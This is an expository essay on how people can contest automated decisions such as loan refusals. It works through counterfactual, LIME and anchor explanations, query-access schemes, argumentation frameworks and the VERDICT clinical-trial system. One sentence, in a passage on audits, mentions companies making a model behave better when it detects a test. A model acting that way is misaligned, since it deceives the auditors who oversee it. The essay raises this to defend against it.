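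*SemTree* (2026) applies readable decision trees to content moderation, where a policy often combines a prohibition with an exemption. After exemptions were added to one tree, it missed three listings it should have caught. Each miss came from a named exemption, so a reviewer knew which part of the tree to inspect and repair.

A bank could also exempt arrears that date from a documented stay in hospital. That would help other applicants with the same history, including those who never complained. But the bank would first have to decide that the applicant's objection was good and applied to other people, and then start asking everyone about hospital stays, which some would rather keep private. The exemption would only record a revision that people at the bank had already made.

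Being able to edit the model so that it approves the applicant is not a reason to do so. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) found that almost any individual's decision in flexible credit models and similar systems can be reversed with almost no loss of accuracy. The bank could therefore produce an accurate model that approves the applicant whether or not she had ever been in hospital, so its reason for approving her has to come from her evidence.

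Some choices are also hard to undo with any of these methods. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers who worked on AI at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Contestability came up in eight of the interviews, and one interviewee said that if a result is sensitive to early assumptions or choices, developers won't be able to "run things again with different assumptions and choices". Editing tools have improved since those interviews in early 2021, but a bank that never recorded why its borrowers fell behind still can't go back and ask them all.

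### Accountability belongs to the institution

One objection to the whole argument is that a classifier doesn't need to revise its own decisions if people can revise them. A bank's accounting software can't handle appeals either, and people accept this because the bank has staff who can. Under the Australian government's AI ethics principles, which the CSIRO interviews were about, the people responsible for each phase of a system are likewise accountable for its outcomes.

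This reply is correct, and it limits what the argument can prove. The applicant's dispute is with the bank, and a bank that uses a classifier can still be fully accountable to her. One CSIRO interviewee described a clinical system in which clinicians could put a patient forward for the next stage of review even if the classifier hadn't flagged the patient as high risk. The decision about the patient was therefore open to revision even though the classifier's output stayed the same.

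The bank still needs something besides the classifier, because if its loan officers may only correct the data and run the model again, the bank can respond only to the income objection. Somebody also has to accept the job of responding. The CSIRO interviewees disagreed about who that was. One thought that a technology's creators are as responsible for what happens to it as the people who decide how to use it. Another said that developers don't control whether a system still works in ten years and shouldn't really care.

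No fixed rule can revise itself, whether or not a computer learned it. A lender in 1970 might have used a printed table that took six points off for arrears, and that table couldn't have taken a hospital stay into account either. But the people who wrote it could have explained to a loan officer why they took off six points and whether their reason applied to someone who was ill. The training algorithm produced 0.6 because that value fitted the past loans. A loan officer using the classifier can learn that borrowers with arrears repaid less often, but she has nobody to ask whether the reason for the number applies to someone who was ill, because nobody chose it.

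### Interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations making high-stakes decisions should stop trying to explain opaque models and instead use models that people can understand. *Beyond XAI* (Pi, 2023) reports that opaque models were still the dominant practice and that many people believed they were more accurate. Miller and Blume's results support Rudin's argument, because their simplest models were about as accurate as the neural networks and gave individuals much steadier estimates.

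An interpretable model makes it far easier to object to a decision. The applicant could see that her postcode lowered her score by 0.3, and a reviewer could find the faulty branch of a decision tree. But our bank's model is already interpretable, since anyone could add up its starting value and three adjustments by hand, and it still has no input for the hospital stay.

Leofante and colleagues illustrate the same limit with a lender whose rules are entirely visible. Applicants who have a job and have taken no career breaks count as continuously employed. The lender gives loans to everyone who is continuously employed and to nobody else. A mother who has taken parental leave can see which rule excluded her and object that it penalises parents, but the lender will keep refusing her until somebody changes the rule. Leofante and colleagues therefore argue that a contestable system needs a method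 of "redress" in addition to its model and its explanations. Here, that could mean an exception for breaks taken for parental leave or training. For models trained on data, they expect redress to require retraining in some cases.

Readable models can also change considerably in both structure and predictions when a company updates them, according to *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (2026). A customer who has prepared an objection to last year's rule may find that the insurer now uses a different one.

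### Passing uncertain cases to a person

If the bank abstained in uncertain cases, as Hüllermeier suggests, those cases would go to a loan officer, who can read a hospital letter. Prastalo and Jablonka needed only one more training run to identify unstable cases. They ranked the molecules by how much the two versions of their model disagreed, and reviewing the top 30% would have caught between 58% and 100% of the predictions that flipped. A bank that did the same would probably send our applicant to an officer, because her score is close to the threshold.

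This reply accepts that some cases need a person, and it gives the bank a workable way to find many of them. But the method relies on the model's features, so it can miss people whose most important fact isn't among them. Suppose the model subtracts 2.0 for arrears with three or more lenders. A man with such arrears and no other adjustments has a total of 0.3 and an estimate of 0.57. Every version of the model might put him well below the threshold, so the bank would treat his refusal as a clear case. Yet a single stay in hospital may have caused all three sets of arrears. If the officer disregarded them, the man's estimate would be 0.91.

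Freiesleben and colleagues argue that decision-makers have an especially strong reason to consider extra evidence when the model performs poorly or its prediction for someone is uncertain. That is a good reason for the bank to invite evidence from people near the threshold, but it should consider evidence from others too. The man with three sets of arrears should be able to reach a loan officer by sending in his hospital letter, however low his score. At the very least, the officer needs to see the letter as well as the score, and must be allowed to give him the loan.

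## What explanations of a classifier can prove

People who want to contest a bank's decision need to know what to object to. Researchers in explainable AI develop methods for describing why a model gave a particular output, and many legal scholars and ethicists expect these descriptions to help people contest decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues complain that this literature is often vague about how the descriptions would help. They examined the most common methods closely and found that explanations prove much less than people hope.

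### Three ways to explain a refusal

Developers need these methods mainly for models too complicated to read, but the methods are easier to follow on our bank's simple model. There, a monthly income above 3,000 euros adds 0.4 to the score, arrears subtract 0.6 and certain postcodes subtract 0.3. Both deductions apply to the applicant and her recorded income is 2,300 euros, so she scores 1.4 when she needs about 1.61.

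A counterfactual explanation describes how the output would have differed if certain features had been different. To find one, a program changes the applicant's features, reruns the model, and looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision. In her case, any one of three changes would reverse it. A higher income would bring her total to 1.8, a record without arrears to 2.0, and a different postcode to 1.7. Which change is smallest depends on how one compares 700 euros a month with a new address, and the model doesn't define that comparison.

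LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model around one case. The program makes up variations on the applicant, records the bank's estimate for each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. Three yes-or-no features allow only eight combinations. If the program weighted all eight equally, the fitted sum would add about 4 percentage points to the estimated probability of repayment for a high income, and subtract about 6 for arrears and about 3 for the postcode.

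The Anchors method searches for a short list of conditions that keep the output the same. An anchor's precision is the share of similar cases meeting its conditions that get the same decision. For the applicant, an anchor with perfect precision has to include her low income, her arrears and her postcode, because changing any one of them would get her approved. For the man with arrears at three or more lenders, the arrears alone are enough. They take 2.0 off his total, which then can't exceed 0.7 whatever his income or address, so he is certain to be refused.

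All these methods work by varying the model's features. None of them could reveal that the bank had overlooked a hospital stay.

### When an explanation clashes with an intuition

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argued in 2018 that people need to combine an explanation with their own intuitions to contest a decision. If the explanation conflicts with what they know about the world, something may be wrong with the model.

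Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on the German credit data without limiting its growth, and it refused a borrower who had asked for 1,344. The nearest counterfactual was a request for 1,382, which the tree would have approved. LIME also gave the requested amount a positive weight, though most people would expect a larger loan to be harder to get. The example is extreme because they picked the refused applicant whose counterfactual was closest. The tree was also a poor model. It was right 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right 70% of the time.

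They distinguish three kinds of intuition, each suited to one of the methods:

- Continuity: people with very similar features should get the same decision. A counterfactual can conflict with this.
- Monotonicity: more of a good thing, such as income, shouldn't lower the estimate. A LIME weight with the wrong sign conflicts with this.
- Reasons: certain facts are enough to justify approval or refusal. An anchor that leads to the opposite decision conflicts with this.

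Each kind of intuition can be mistaken. A lender may rightly treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. Very high incomes sometimes come from volatile self-employment, and a large salary may not make up for large debts. When an intuition is wrong, a conflict with it proves nothing about the model.

### An error somewhere nearby

Even a correct intuition doesn't get the applicant very far. To explain why, Freiesleben and colleagues define two weak kinds of error. As before, $\hat{p}$ and $\hat{d}$ are the bank's estimate and decision, $p$ is the true probability of repayment, and $d$ is the epistemically correct decision that follows from it. Let $x$ be the applicant's features and $\epsilon$ a small distance. Her decision is "somewhere contestable" if the model decides wrongly about at least one possible person $x'$ in her neighbourhood:

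$$\|x' - x\| < \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{d}(x') \neq d(x').$$

The model is "somewhere inaccurate" if $\hat{p}(x') \neq p(x')$ for at least one such person. This condition is weaker still, because an estimate can be wrong without changing the decision.

By Theorem 1, if an applicant and her counterfactual are close together and ought to get the same decision, one of the two decisions is contestable. The model refuses one and approves the other, so exactly one decision is wrong, but the counterfactual doesn't show which.

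Their counterexample shows that the wrong decision may be the other person's. Suppose a model has one feature, which runs from 0 to 1 and equals the true probability of repayment, and the bank approves anyone above 0.5. The model has learned a badly distorted version of this:

$$\hat{p}(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & \text{if } x < 0.5 \\ 2 - 2x & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A man whose true probability of repaying is 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40, so the bank refuses him. If his true probability were 0.26, the estimate would be 0.52 and the bank would approve him. He can fairly complain that such a small difference shouldn't change the decision. But the refusal is correct because he is unlikely to repay, and the mistake is that the bank would lend to someone at 0.26. Correcting that mistake would deny the other applicant a loan without helping the man who complained.

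Theorem 2 concerns LIME and reaches a weaker conclusion. If a feature ought to raise the estimate but LIME gives it a negative weight, the model is somewhere inaccurate, provided that LIME's simple model fits well enough. Let $g$ be that simple model, $\pi$ a random variation on the applicant with independently drawn features, and $w_k$ the weight on feature $k$. The fit is good enough if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g(\pi) - \hat{p}(\pi))^2\big] < \mathrm{Var}(w_k \pi_k).$$

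The left side of this condition is LIME's average squared error, and the right side is how much the feature's contribution varies across the neighbourhood. Without the condition, the wrong sign might be LIME's mistake rather than the bank's. Even with it, every decision in the neighbourhood may be right. In the distorted model above, the estimate falls as the feature rises from 0.5 to 0.7, which is the wrong direction, but the model correctly approves everyone in that range.

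Theorem 3 concerns anchors. Suppose a sound rule requires approval for everyone with certain features, while an anchor leads to refusal with precision $1-\delta$. If more than a share $\delta$ of the applicant's neighbourhood meets both sets of conditions, the model must be wrongly refusing some of those people, because the anchor has too few exceptions to cover them all. In the German data, the model refused all 83 past borrowers covered by an anchor based on the checking account and a long loan period. Freiesleben and colleagues compared this anchor with a rule that borrowers with long loans and a certain level of savings should be accepted. Ten borrowers met the conditions of both, so if the rule is right, the model was wrong to refuse them.

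A borrower who is one of those ten has a much stronger case than the theorem suggests. If the rule is sound and covers her, refusing her was epistemically incorrect, and the error is in the decision about her. She can prove this with the rule and the refusal letter, without the anchor. In Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample for this theorem, the person falls outside the rule and only some neighbours fall inside it.

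They rank the possible errors by how strong a reason each gives for reversing a decision:

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively contestable | The bank refused someone who would have repaid | Relevant facts that no feature records |
| Epistemically contestable | The refusal doesn't follow from the true probability for her features | Wrong feature values, or a split among equally good models |
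| Somewhere contestable | The model decides wrongly about someone similar | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccurate | An estimate is wrong for someone similar | A LIME weight that conflicts with a sound intuition |

If the bank has her features right, an error at the epistemic level implies errors at the two levels below it. An error at the top level does not imply an epistemic error, because the bank can be epistemically correct to refuse someone who would have repaid. The top level ranks highest because it concerns what the bank wants to know. Freiesleben and colleagues regard facts like the hospital stay as the closest people can usually get to proving an error at that level.

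They call a conflict with an intuition a very weak signal, because most models are wrong somewhere. That is fair for LIME, but a close counterfactual is stronger evidence. If two nearly identical people ought to get the same decision and don't, one of two known decisions is wrong, and it may well be the one being challenged. This seems enough to trigger a review under Huang and Grote's standard, but not to reverse the decision.

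### Discrimination, exceptions and bad data

The theorems take the bank's aims as given and cover only whether its beliefs are right. Huang and Grote also consider objections to the grounds of a decision, where a counterfactual can prove more. In their example, Kenji is rejected for a job he would have got with one more year of experience, or if he had been white. The extra year may be the smaller change by the employer's measure. Huang and Grote argue that he should still be able to rely on the counterfactual about race, because race is not a legitimate reason to reject him. This objection doesn't depend on whether the model predicted his performance correctly.

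A counterfactual is often only part of the case against a decision. Several employers rejected Kyle Behm after personality tests. To challenge them, he would have needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview, and then to show that his bipolar disorder caused the low result and had no bearing on the work. Another candidate with the same score and the same counterfactual might have a record of poor performance during illness, and so be unable to show that the illness had no bearing on the work.

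We can also vary only the features that a model contains. Our bank's model has no feature for ethnicity, so changing the applicant's ethnicity would not change the output, even if her postcode acted as a proxy for it. The bank could then truthfully tell her that she would have been refused whatever her ethnicity, and she would have to look at the postcode to find the problem.

In other cases, the model is accurate in general but has learned a pattern that doesn't fit one person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model puts at high risk of chronic fatigue. The model would have put him at lower risk if he ate meat, which makes sense because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, and patients with it tend to have too much iron. If the model is right about 95% of people, his disorder is a reason to think he is in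 the other 5%.

The counterfactual shows Yaojun which pattern to challenge, but he has to supply the diagnosis himself and know enough about iron and anaemia to connect it to that pattern. Thalassaemia can also cause anaemia and tiredness by itself. Even if he is right that the model's reasoning doesn't apply to him, he may still be at high risk, so a doctor should reconsider the prediction instead of simply reversing it.

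Explanations are least efficient at revealing mistakes in the data or in a calculation, since a counterfactual exposes a wrong record only if it concerns that record. Huang and Grote suggest a simpler remedy, which is to ask people to check their records. This would catch the swapped digits in the applicant's record whichever explanation the bank chose. It might not catch a faulty formula, such as one that miscalculated a debt-to-income ratio from correct figures, unless the bank also showed her the result.

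### Which explanation the bank gives

Most research on counterfactuals concerns recourse, where the advice should involve features that people can change, like savings or work experience. A claim of discrimination usually involves features people can't easily change, such as race, sex or age. A program designed to find the most useful advice will therefore tend to leave out the counterfactuals that would most help someone make that claim.

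Checking for discrimination may also require changing several features together. Suppose a lender's model subtracted 0.15 from an applicant's total for being a woman and another 0.15 for belonging to an ethnic minority. A woman from a minority with a total of 1.4 needs about 0.21 more to be approved. Changing only her sex or only her ethnicity would not get her the loan, but changing both would. With $n$ suspect yes-or-no features, there are $2^n - 1$ combinations to check, which is 7 for three features, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty.

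Huang and Grote conclude that providing enough counterfactuals takes substantial resources, although each one takes few. With ten features, a computer can run a small model a thousand times almost instantly, so computing is probably not most of the work. But someone still has to work out which results matter to a particular applicant, because a letter listing all 1,023 would be useless to her.

The bank has to choose what to include, and it has its own interests. Our applicant's refusal has at least three true counterfactual explanations. The one about her income would expose a clerical error, and the one about her postcode might lead to a discrimination complaint. The one about her arrears would only leave her waiting for them to drop off her record. Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call it "explanation hacking" when decision-makers select explanations that serve themselves. They propose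 that people should get the explanation that best helps them understand the reasons for the decision. Huang and Grote reply that this isn't enough, because a candidate who would have been accepted had she been of another race has grounds to object even if race wasn't the main reason for her rejection.

This kind of selection need not be deliberate. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes an experiment by the economist Alex Chan in which participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender. They were keen to use AI predictions, but when profit conflicted with fairness, they avoided explanations that would have made them face the conflict. If a bank's staff prefer not to know why its model refuses applicants, the bank is unlikely to volunteer the explanation that would embarrass it most.

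### Letting people ask their own questions

Three proposals from 2026 would let people choose the questions. The simplest, Freiesleben and colleagues' what-if access, is meant mainly for checking whether correcting a mistake would change the decision.

Huang and Grote also propose that caseworkers help applicants. They compare the applicant to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows everything about his daily life but not which part of it matters. A doctor finds out by asking the right questions, and a caseworker who knew the model and had seen earlier disputes could do the same. Applicants could also get a summary of the features that usually matter most, so they don't waste their queries.

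*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) sets out the most detailed scheme, which it calls "counterfactual interrogation". A rejected person would have 30 days to request access and could then run up to 50 queries on the version of the model that made the decision. Each query would return a score, a confidence interval and a percentile rank. If the organisation hadn't kept that version, the presumption would be in the person's favour. Regulators would list variations that shouldn't matter, such as a different spelling of a name, and a standard set of tests would use 10 to 15 of the queries.

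Stewart gives the invented example of Maria, a 58-year-old engineer whom a hiring system scores at 0.42, below its threshold of 0.60. Her score rises to 0.71 when she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and to 0.69 when she replaces the names of older technologies in her CV with newer ones. She has grounds to appeal if a change moves her across the threshold, or by more than 15 percentile points, or by more than 5 if she is already close to the threshold. She also has grounds if three or more changes fit a known pattern of discrimination. The employer then has to justify the difference.

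This procedure applies the continuity intuition, with a regulator deciding which inputs count as equivalent. It has the same limit, since the two scores might differ because 0.71 is too high, so Stewart makes the difference grounds for an appeal rather than for automatic reversal. People will also disagree about which inputs are equivalent. An employer might have a good reason to treat "25 years" of experience differently from "extensive" experience, and an adjudicator would have to decide.

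Our applicant could use such a system to find both the income error and the effect of her postcode, whatever the bank had put in its letter. She still couldn't ask about her hospital stay, because there would be no box to enter it in.

Stewart doubts that 50 queries would teach people to game a bank's model, as banks may fear, because they would cover less than 1% of the possible inputs to a model with 10 to 50 features. Testers have sent matched applications to American landlords since 1968 to detect discrimination, without the gaming that critics might have predicted. But fraudsters would use answers from a fraud-detection system to avoid getting caught, so Stewart would let only licensed representatives query those systems.

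The 1% figure is not reassuring for simple models. A weighted sum with 20 yes-or-no features has only 21 unknown numbers, the starting value and the 20 weights. Someone who gets exact scores can undo the logistic formula and recover all of them with 21 well-chosen queries. The bank could round the scores or return only the decision, but that would also make the answers less useful to honest applicants. Huang and Grote add that strategic behaviour is easier for people who are already privileged, so it could increase inequality.

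The same weakness affects trade secrets. Stewart's scheme doesn't disclose a model's internals, but that doesn't protect them from a competitor who can reconstruct them. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that access may expose proprietary information, but answer that the right to contest may become meaningless without access. They add that it may be questionable whether a company that can't support challenges should automate the decision at all. Their argument is convincing for a mortgage, but less so for a minor decision that a person could easily review without the model.

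Answering a series of queries may also reveal sensitive information about other people whose data is in the training set. Researchers are developing ways to protect their privacy, but these work only if the number of queries is limited. Huang and Grote therefore see an unavoidable trade-off between protecting privacy and allowing more queries, and would set the limit according to what is at stake.

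Companies could cheat on tests, for example by making a model behave better when it detects one, as some carmakers did with emissions tests. Stewart proposes unannounced audits, along with logs that show whether the system treated test queries like real ones.

### Whether explanations help people object

Researchers have mostly tested whether explanations help people understand or trust a model, rather than whether they help people challenge it. Goedhart, Birbil and Faisal (2026) note that hardly any user experiments compare types of explanation. Their online study compared counterfactuals that give a single value with ones that give a range, and measured understanding and trust. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) compared six styles of explanation for decisions such as loan approvals and medical diagnoses, and found that how well each worked depended heavily on the context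 and the person. A bank therefore can't assume that a format that works for one group of applicants will work for another.

Explanations can improve the decisions of people who use a model. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which 48 participants made parole decisions unaided, with AI advice, and with advice plus explanations based on definitions of fairness. The explanations made their decisions fairer. This benefits prisoners, but it depends on the decision-maker noticing the unfairness, and prisoners had no part in the experiment.

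Professionals don't always respond to an explanation by questioning the output. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about AI systems that recommend drug doses or course placements. The interviewees described 60 actions they might take, based on 12 kinds of information. Some would consult a colleague or call a pharmacist, but one doctor said they would trust the model more if they learned which variables it had used.

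People affected by an algorithmic decision want more than an explanation of the output. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes, asking them to imagine that a system designed for Amsterdam had flagged them for illegal holiday letting. The participants wanted to discuss the decision with officials and outside advisers, get support from the city and from others in the same position, and know who was responsible. The researchers also warn that explaining only the output may keep people from questioning the data, the system's goal or the choice to automate. Because the case was imagined, the interviews show what people think they would need but not whether it would help them win a challenge.

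Advisers may be better able to use explanations. For *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counsellors to design an interface for challenging a system that detects welfare fraud. The counsellors valued both information about the procedure and tools for trying out the model's predictions. Explanations helped them talk to their clients and find reasons to object, but human help remained crucial. This supports Huang and Grote's case for combining what-if queries with caseworkers.

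In Stewart's survey of legal challenges, the quality of the explanation made no visible difference to who won, though cases that reach a court are not typical. *Contestability on the Margins*, a study of algorithmic decisions in public services, recommends more resources for the intermediaries who advocate for applicants, so that these advocates can reach more people. It suggests that a system should offer to put people in touch with an adviser instead of just giving contact details. An explanation could also show which information an applicant should put in context for an appeal. For our applicant, a note beside the arrears would invite her to explain how they came about.

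## Decision systems that state their assumptions and can be rerun

A note inviting the loan applicant to explain her arrears is useful only if the bank's system, or someone at the bank, can take the explanation into account. The bank's model can't, because it has no input for a hospital stay. Several research groups have designed systems meant to do better.

Leofante and colleagues want a decision system that is open to challenge to have a model, explanations, a method of redress, and a way to exchange messages with the person objecting, who must have grounds for the objection. They criticize counterfactual explanations designed for recourse because these give a single answer, allow no follow-up questions, and show none of the steps that led to the decision.

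The system also needs reasons that people can object to, and a description of a calculation may not contain any. In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) give the example of a credit model that puts an applicant's risk of default at 0.8. A popular method called SHAP breaks this score down by feature, starting from the average score of 0.4, adding 0.3 for two recent defaults and 0.2 for a low income, and subtracting 0.1 for a stable job. The applicant could accept all four numbers and still ask why two defaults should be enough to refuse him. Tajouri and colleagues therefore call the breakdown an explanation but not a justification, which would give reasons meant to make the refusal acceptable to him.

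### Arguments that attack each other

Computational argumentation is a branch of AI that represents reasons as separate arguments and works out which of them survive. In its simplest form, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, it needs only a list of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. Our applicant's case might start with three:

- $g$: the bank should grant the loan, because without the arrears she would be above its threshold.
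- $a$: she was in arrears within the past two years, which is a sign that she will fall behind again, so the bank should refuse.
- $h$: she fell behind because she spent six weeks in hospital, and paid soon after she came home, so these arrears are not such a sign.

Here $a$ attacks $g$, and $h$ attacks $a$. The rule is to accept an argument if, for everything that attacks it, some argument we have already accepted attacks the attacker. If $S$ is the set of arguments accepted so far, the next set is

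$$F(S) = \{x : \text{for every } y \text{ attacking } x, \text{ some } z \in S \text{ attacks } y\}.$$

We start with nothing and apply the rule until the set stops changing:

$$F(\emptyset) = \{h\}, \qquad F(\{h\}) = \{h, g\}, \qquad F(\{h, g\}) = \{h, g\}.$$

Before the applicant wrote to the bank, the list contained only the arguments $g$ and $a$. Nothing attacked $a$, so the rule accepted it and the bank refused her. Her letter added $h$. Nothing attacks $h$, so the rule accepts it immediately. Because $h$ defeats $a$, which was the only obstacle to $g$, the refusal no longer stands.

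The loan officer might reply that the illness is likely to return. This argument attacks $h$, which reinstates $a$ and the refusal. If the applicant then sends a surgeon's letter saying she has fully recovered, the loan is approved again. One good argument can change the result here, whereas adding her case to the bank's training data changed the estimate by 0.0001. Anyone who has the two lists can check the outcome by hand.

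The method is crude in that an attack either succeeds or fails. The officer may think that the hospital stay excuses most of the arrears but not all. By the bank's arithmetic, the applicant should get the loan if the arrears deserve a deduction of less than about 0.39 instead of the usual 0.6, but three arguments and two attacks can't express a smaller deduction. Researchers have developed versions in which arguments have degrees of strength, but somebody has to set those strengths. If the officer's argument about the illness and the applicant's argument about the hospital attack each other, the rule accepts neither, nor anything that depends on them, so a person has to decide.

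A person also has to decide that $h$ attacks $a$, meaning that a stay in hospital undermines what arrears usually show. The applicant wants the bank to make this judgement. The formal method only works out what follows from it.

Leofante and colleagues argue that argumentation is "ideally and uniquely suited" to contestable AI because one framework can cover explanations, objections, the exchange between the two sides and the repair. They cite separate research on each part and leave building systems that combine the parts to future work, so the claim that nothing else would do as well is still a conjecture. They also suggest that other formal methods could help, for example by verifying that a model behaves as specified.

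### An appeal as a dialogue

*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) applies argumentation to systems whose workings nobody can see. The appeal leaves the model unchanged and takes the form of a dialogue between the person affected and a representative of the system. The representative speaks first and may simply assert, for example, that a loan should be rejected. The applicant can reply that it shouldn't, also without giving a reason, and the representative must then give one. The applicant therefore doesn't have to prove anything until the representative has justified the rejection.

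In their example, the representative says that the applicant can't have a youth loan because he is over 18. He replies that he can, because he is under 25 and unemployed. If the loan's conditions contain an exception for unemployed people under 25, his argument is stronger and wins. The representative could still dispute his age by pointing to an identity card that shows he is 26. Arguments that rest on recorded facts are generally the strongest, but even this one fails if somebody misread the card. The side left without a strong enough reply loses the appeal.

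Objections in this scheme can concern more than facts. Dignum and colleagues' list includes complaints that the decision is unfair, that the institution applied the wrong rule, and that it approved somebody else with the same characteristics. The applicant could therefore raise her objection to the use of her postcode, which a theory covering only the accuracy of the bank's beliefs did not allow for.

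However, if a computer is to judge the appeal, or help judge it, the institution must fix a strict list of the kinds of argument and evidence it allows. If hospital letters aren't on the list, the applicant has the same problem she had with the classifier: she has a good reason that the system can't use. Dignum and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest letting people contest the list too. That would help only if a person hears the second complaint, since the computer would judge it by the disputed list. The scheme is a proposal, and they report no trial of it with real appeals.

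Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer built Algocate, a prototype for challenging and justifying decisions, and applied it to credit. Algocate requires a justification to refer to a norm that is independent of the model and to show that the norm applies to the case. To defend a refusal, a bank would therefore have to cite something like a lending policy, which the applicant could examine and dispute, rather than its model's low score.

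A system of this kind can only use norms that somebody has supplied. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) proposes another rule-based way to contest decisions and describes the same limitation in its own approach. People have to express the norms accurately in a language that a computer can process, and this becomes difficult when applying them takes a lot of knowledge about the world or reasoning about causes. Our applicant's case depends on what caused the arrears. The bank might write a rule that arrears don't count if they result from something outside the borrower's control, but it would then have to say whether that covers a skiing accident, a divorce or an employer who paid late.

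These systems can still be useful despite this serious objection. A bank could start with its existing rules and add exceptions as people win appeals, much as courts develop rules from cases. A loan officer would have to hear any argument the rules didn't yet cover.

### From a patient's record to a decision

Clinical trials are a favourable setting for this approach, because every trial publishes its requirements. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* presents VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient meets them. The paper defines an accountable decision-maker as a function with four outputs:

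$$\text{DECIDE}(y, x, \Pi) = (d, \gamma, \rho, \delta).$$

The inputs are the requirements $y$, the patient's case $x$ and a set of policies $\Pi$ for handling information missing from the record. The outputs are the decision $d$, a trace $\gamma$ of the logical steps that led to it, the assumptions $\rho$ and the pivotal conditions $\delta$. The assumptions are values that the decision relies on but that neither the record nor the policies establish. The pivotal conditions are those that would reverse the decision if they changed, so anyone can test the definition by changing them, running the system again and checking whether the decision is reversed.

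VERDICT uses a language model to read the documents and a logical solver to decide. The solver takes a set of conditions on numbers and yes-or-no facts and determines whether all the conditions can be true together. If they can, it finds values that make them true.

A hypothetical trial requires patients to be at least 18 and to have a kidney filtration rate, $k$, of at least 60. A 64-year-old woman wants to take part, but her record contains no kidney test.

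1. The language model translates the requirements into a formula, $\phi = (\text{age} \geq 18) \wedge (k \geq 60)$. It finds her age in the record and marks it as observed. It finds nothing about her kidneys, so it looks for a policy. Suppose the hospital's policy is to leave missing test results open. The value of $k$ is then marked as unresolved.
2. The solver checks whether $\phi$ can be true for someone aged 64. It can, for instance if $k$ is 75, so she is eligible.
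3. The solver lists its assumptions. It picked 75 arbitrarily, so VERDICT reports the requirement instead, which is that her rate is at least 60.
4. The solver looks for the smallest change that would make her ineligible. A rate below 60 would do it.
5. The language model writes all this up for the clinician: she is eligible, provided that a test confirms her kidney function.

In the fourth step, the solver could just as well report her age under this definition, because an age below 18 would also make her ineligible and VERDICT gives every change the same weight. That would be correct but unhelpful. A hospital could avoid this by giving more weight to facts that can't change.

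If the test comes back at 48, the hospital enters the result and runs the solver again. The two conditions now contradict the record, so she is ineligible, and the pivotal condition is the test result. If the hospital's policy had instead counted a missing result as a failure, VERDICT would have refused her at the start. Its record would show that the refusal came from the policy and not from a test result, so she would know to ask for a test.

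### Results and remaining errors

The paper tested VERDICT on two collections of patient-trial pairs, using several language models. It compared VERDICT with programs in which a language model reads the documents and decides by itself. On the second collection, it also compared VERDICT with another system that uses a solver. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of patients a system calls eligible who really are eligible with the share of all eligible patients it finds. A perfect score is 1.

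| Collection | Language model | VERDICT | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 552 pairs | GPT-4.1 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| 552 pairs | GPT-4o | 0.836 | 0.806 |
| 552 pairs | GPT-4o-mini | 0.754 | 0.691 |
| 363 pairs | GPT-5-mini | 0.828 | 0.776 |
| 363 pairs | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.704 |
| 363 pairs | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.738 | 0.663 |

VERDICT came first every time, though with GPT-4.1 the margin was small. The second collection is the better evidence, because its reference answers come from human assessors. For the 552 pairs, the reference answers are majority votes among five differently worded runs of GPT-5. A clinician checked 32 of these answers, chosen to include many disputed cases, and initially disagreed with 15. After reading the reasoning behind the votes, the clinician called ten of the 15 ambiguous. All the patient records were synthetic, and they were shorter and tidier than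 real ones.

With GPT-5-mini, VERDICT disagreed with the reference answers on 59 of the 363 pairs, and the researchers traced each disagreement to its source. Only ten came from errors in translating ordinary language into logic. Another 31 arose because the patient's record lacked some information and VERDICT filled the gap differently from the assessors. In 14 cases, the assessors had apparently judged whether a trial was relevant to a patient rather than whether the patient strictly qualified. The remaining four involved requirements that nobody could check from a patient's record, or a trial description with a missing section.

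Mistranslation is still the most troubling of these, because it is the hardest for a patient to notice. In one case the language model changed an "or" to an "and". In at least four of the 40 trials the researchers audited, it dropped one end of a numerical range, so "aged 18 to 65" became "at least 18". The solver then derives the wrong decision through valid logic. The paper warns that a formal trace may even lead reviewers to check the extracted facts less carefully. VERDICT links each condition to the original text, but a reviewer must compare the two to find such a mistake.

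The gaps in the records are a different problem because there may be no correct way to fill them. One of the paper's examples is a 65-year-old man who became short of breath after a hip replacement. The trial was for patients with a confirmed clot in the lung. VERDICT declared him eligible based on his age and listed 12 items for staff to confirm, including the clot. The reference answer was also "eligible", and listing the assumptions is far better than hiding them. But with that many items unconfirmed, the decision is closer to inviting him for an examination than to finding him eligible.

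A stricter policy would turn such patients away, and the paper points out that this would most affect people with sparse medical records. Sparse records are more common among patients who often change doctors or have poor insurance. These mistakes would also tend to stay hidden, because nobody reviews the cases of patients the system never put forward. Patients and clinicians therefore have reason to argue about the choice of policy, and VERDICT at least puts that choice in writing.

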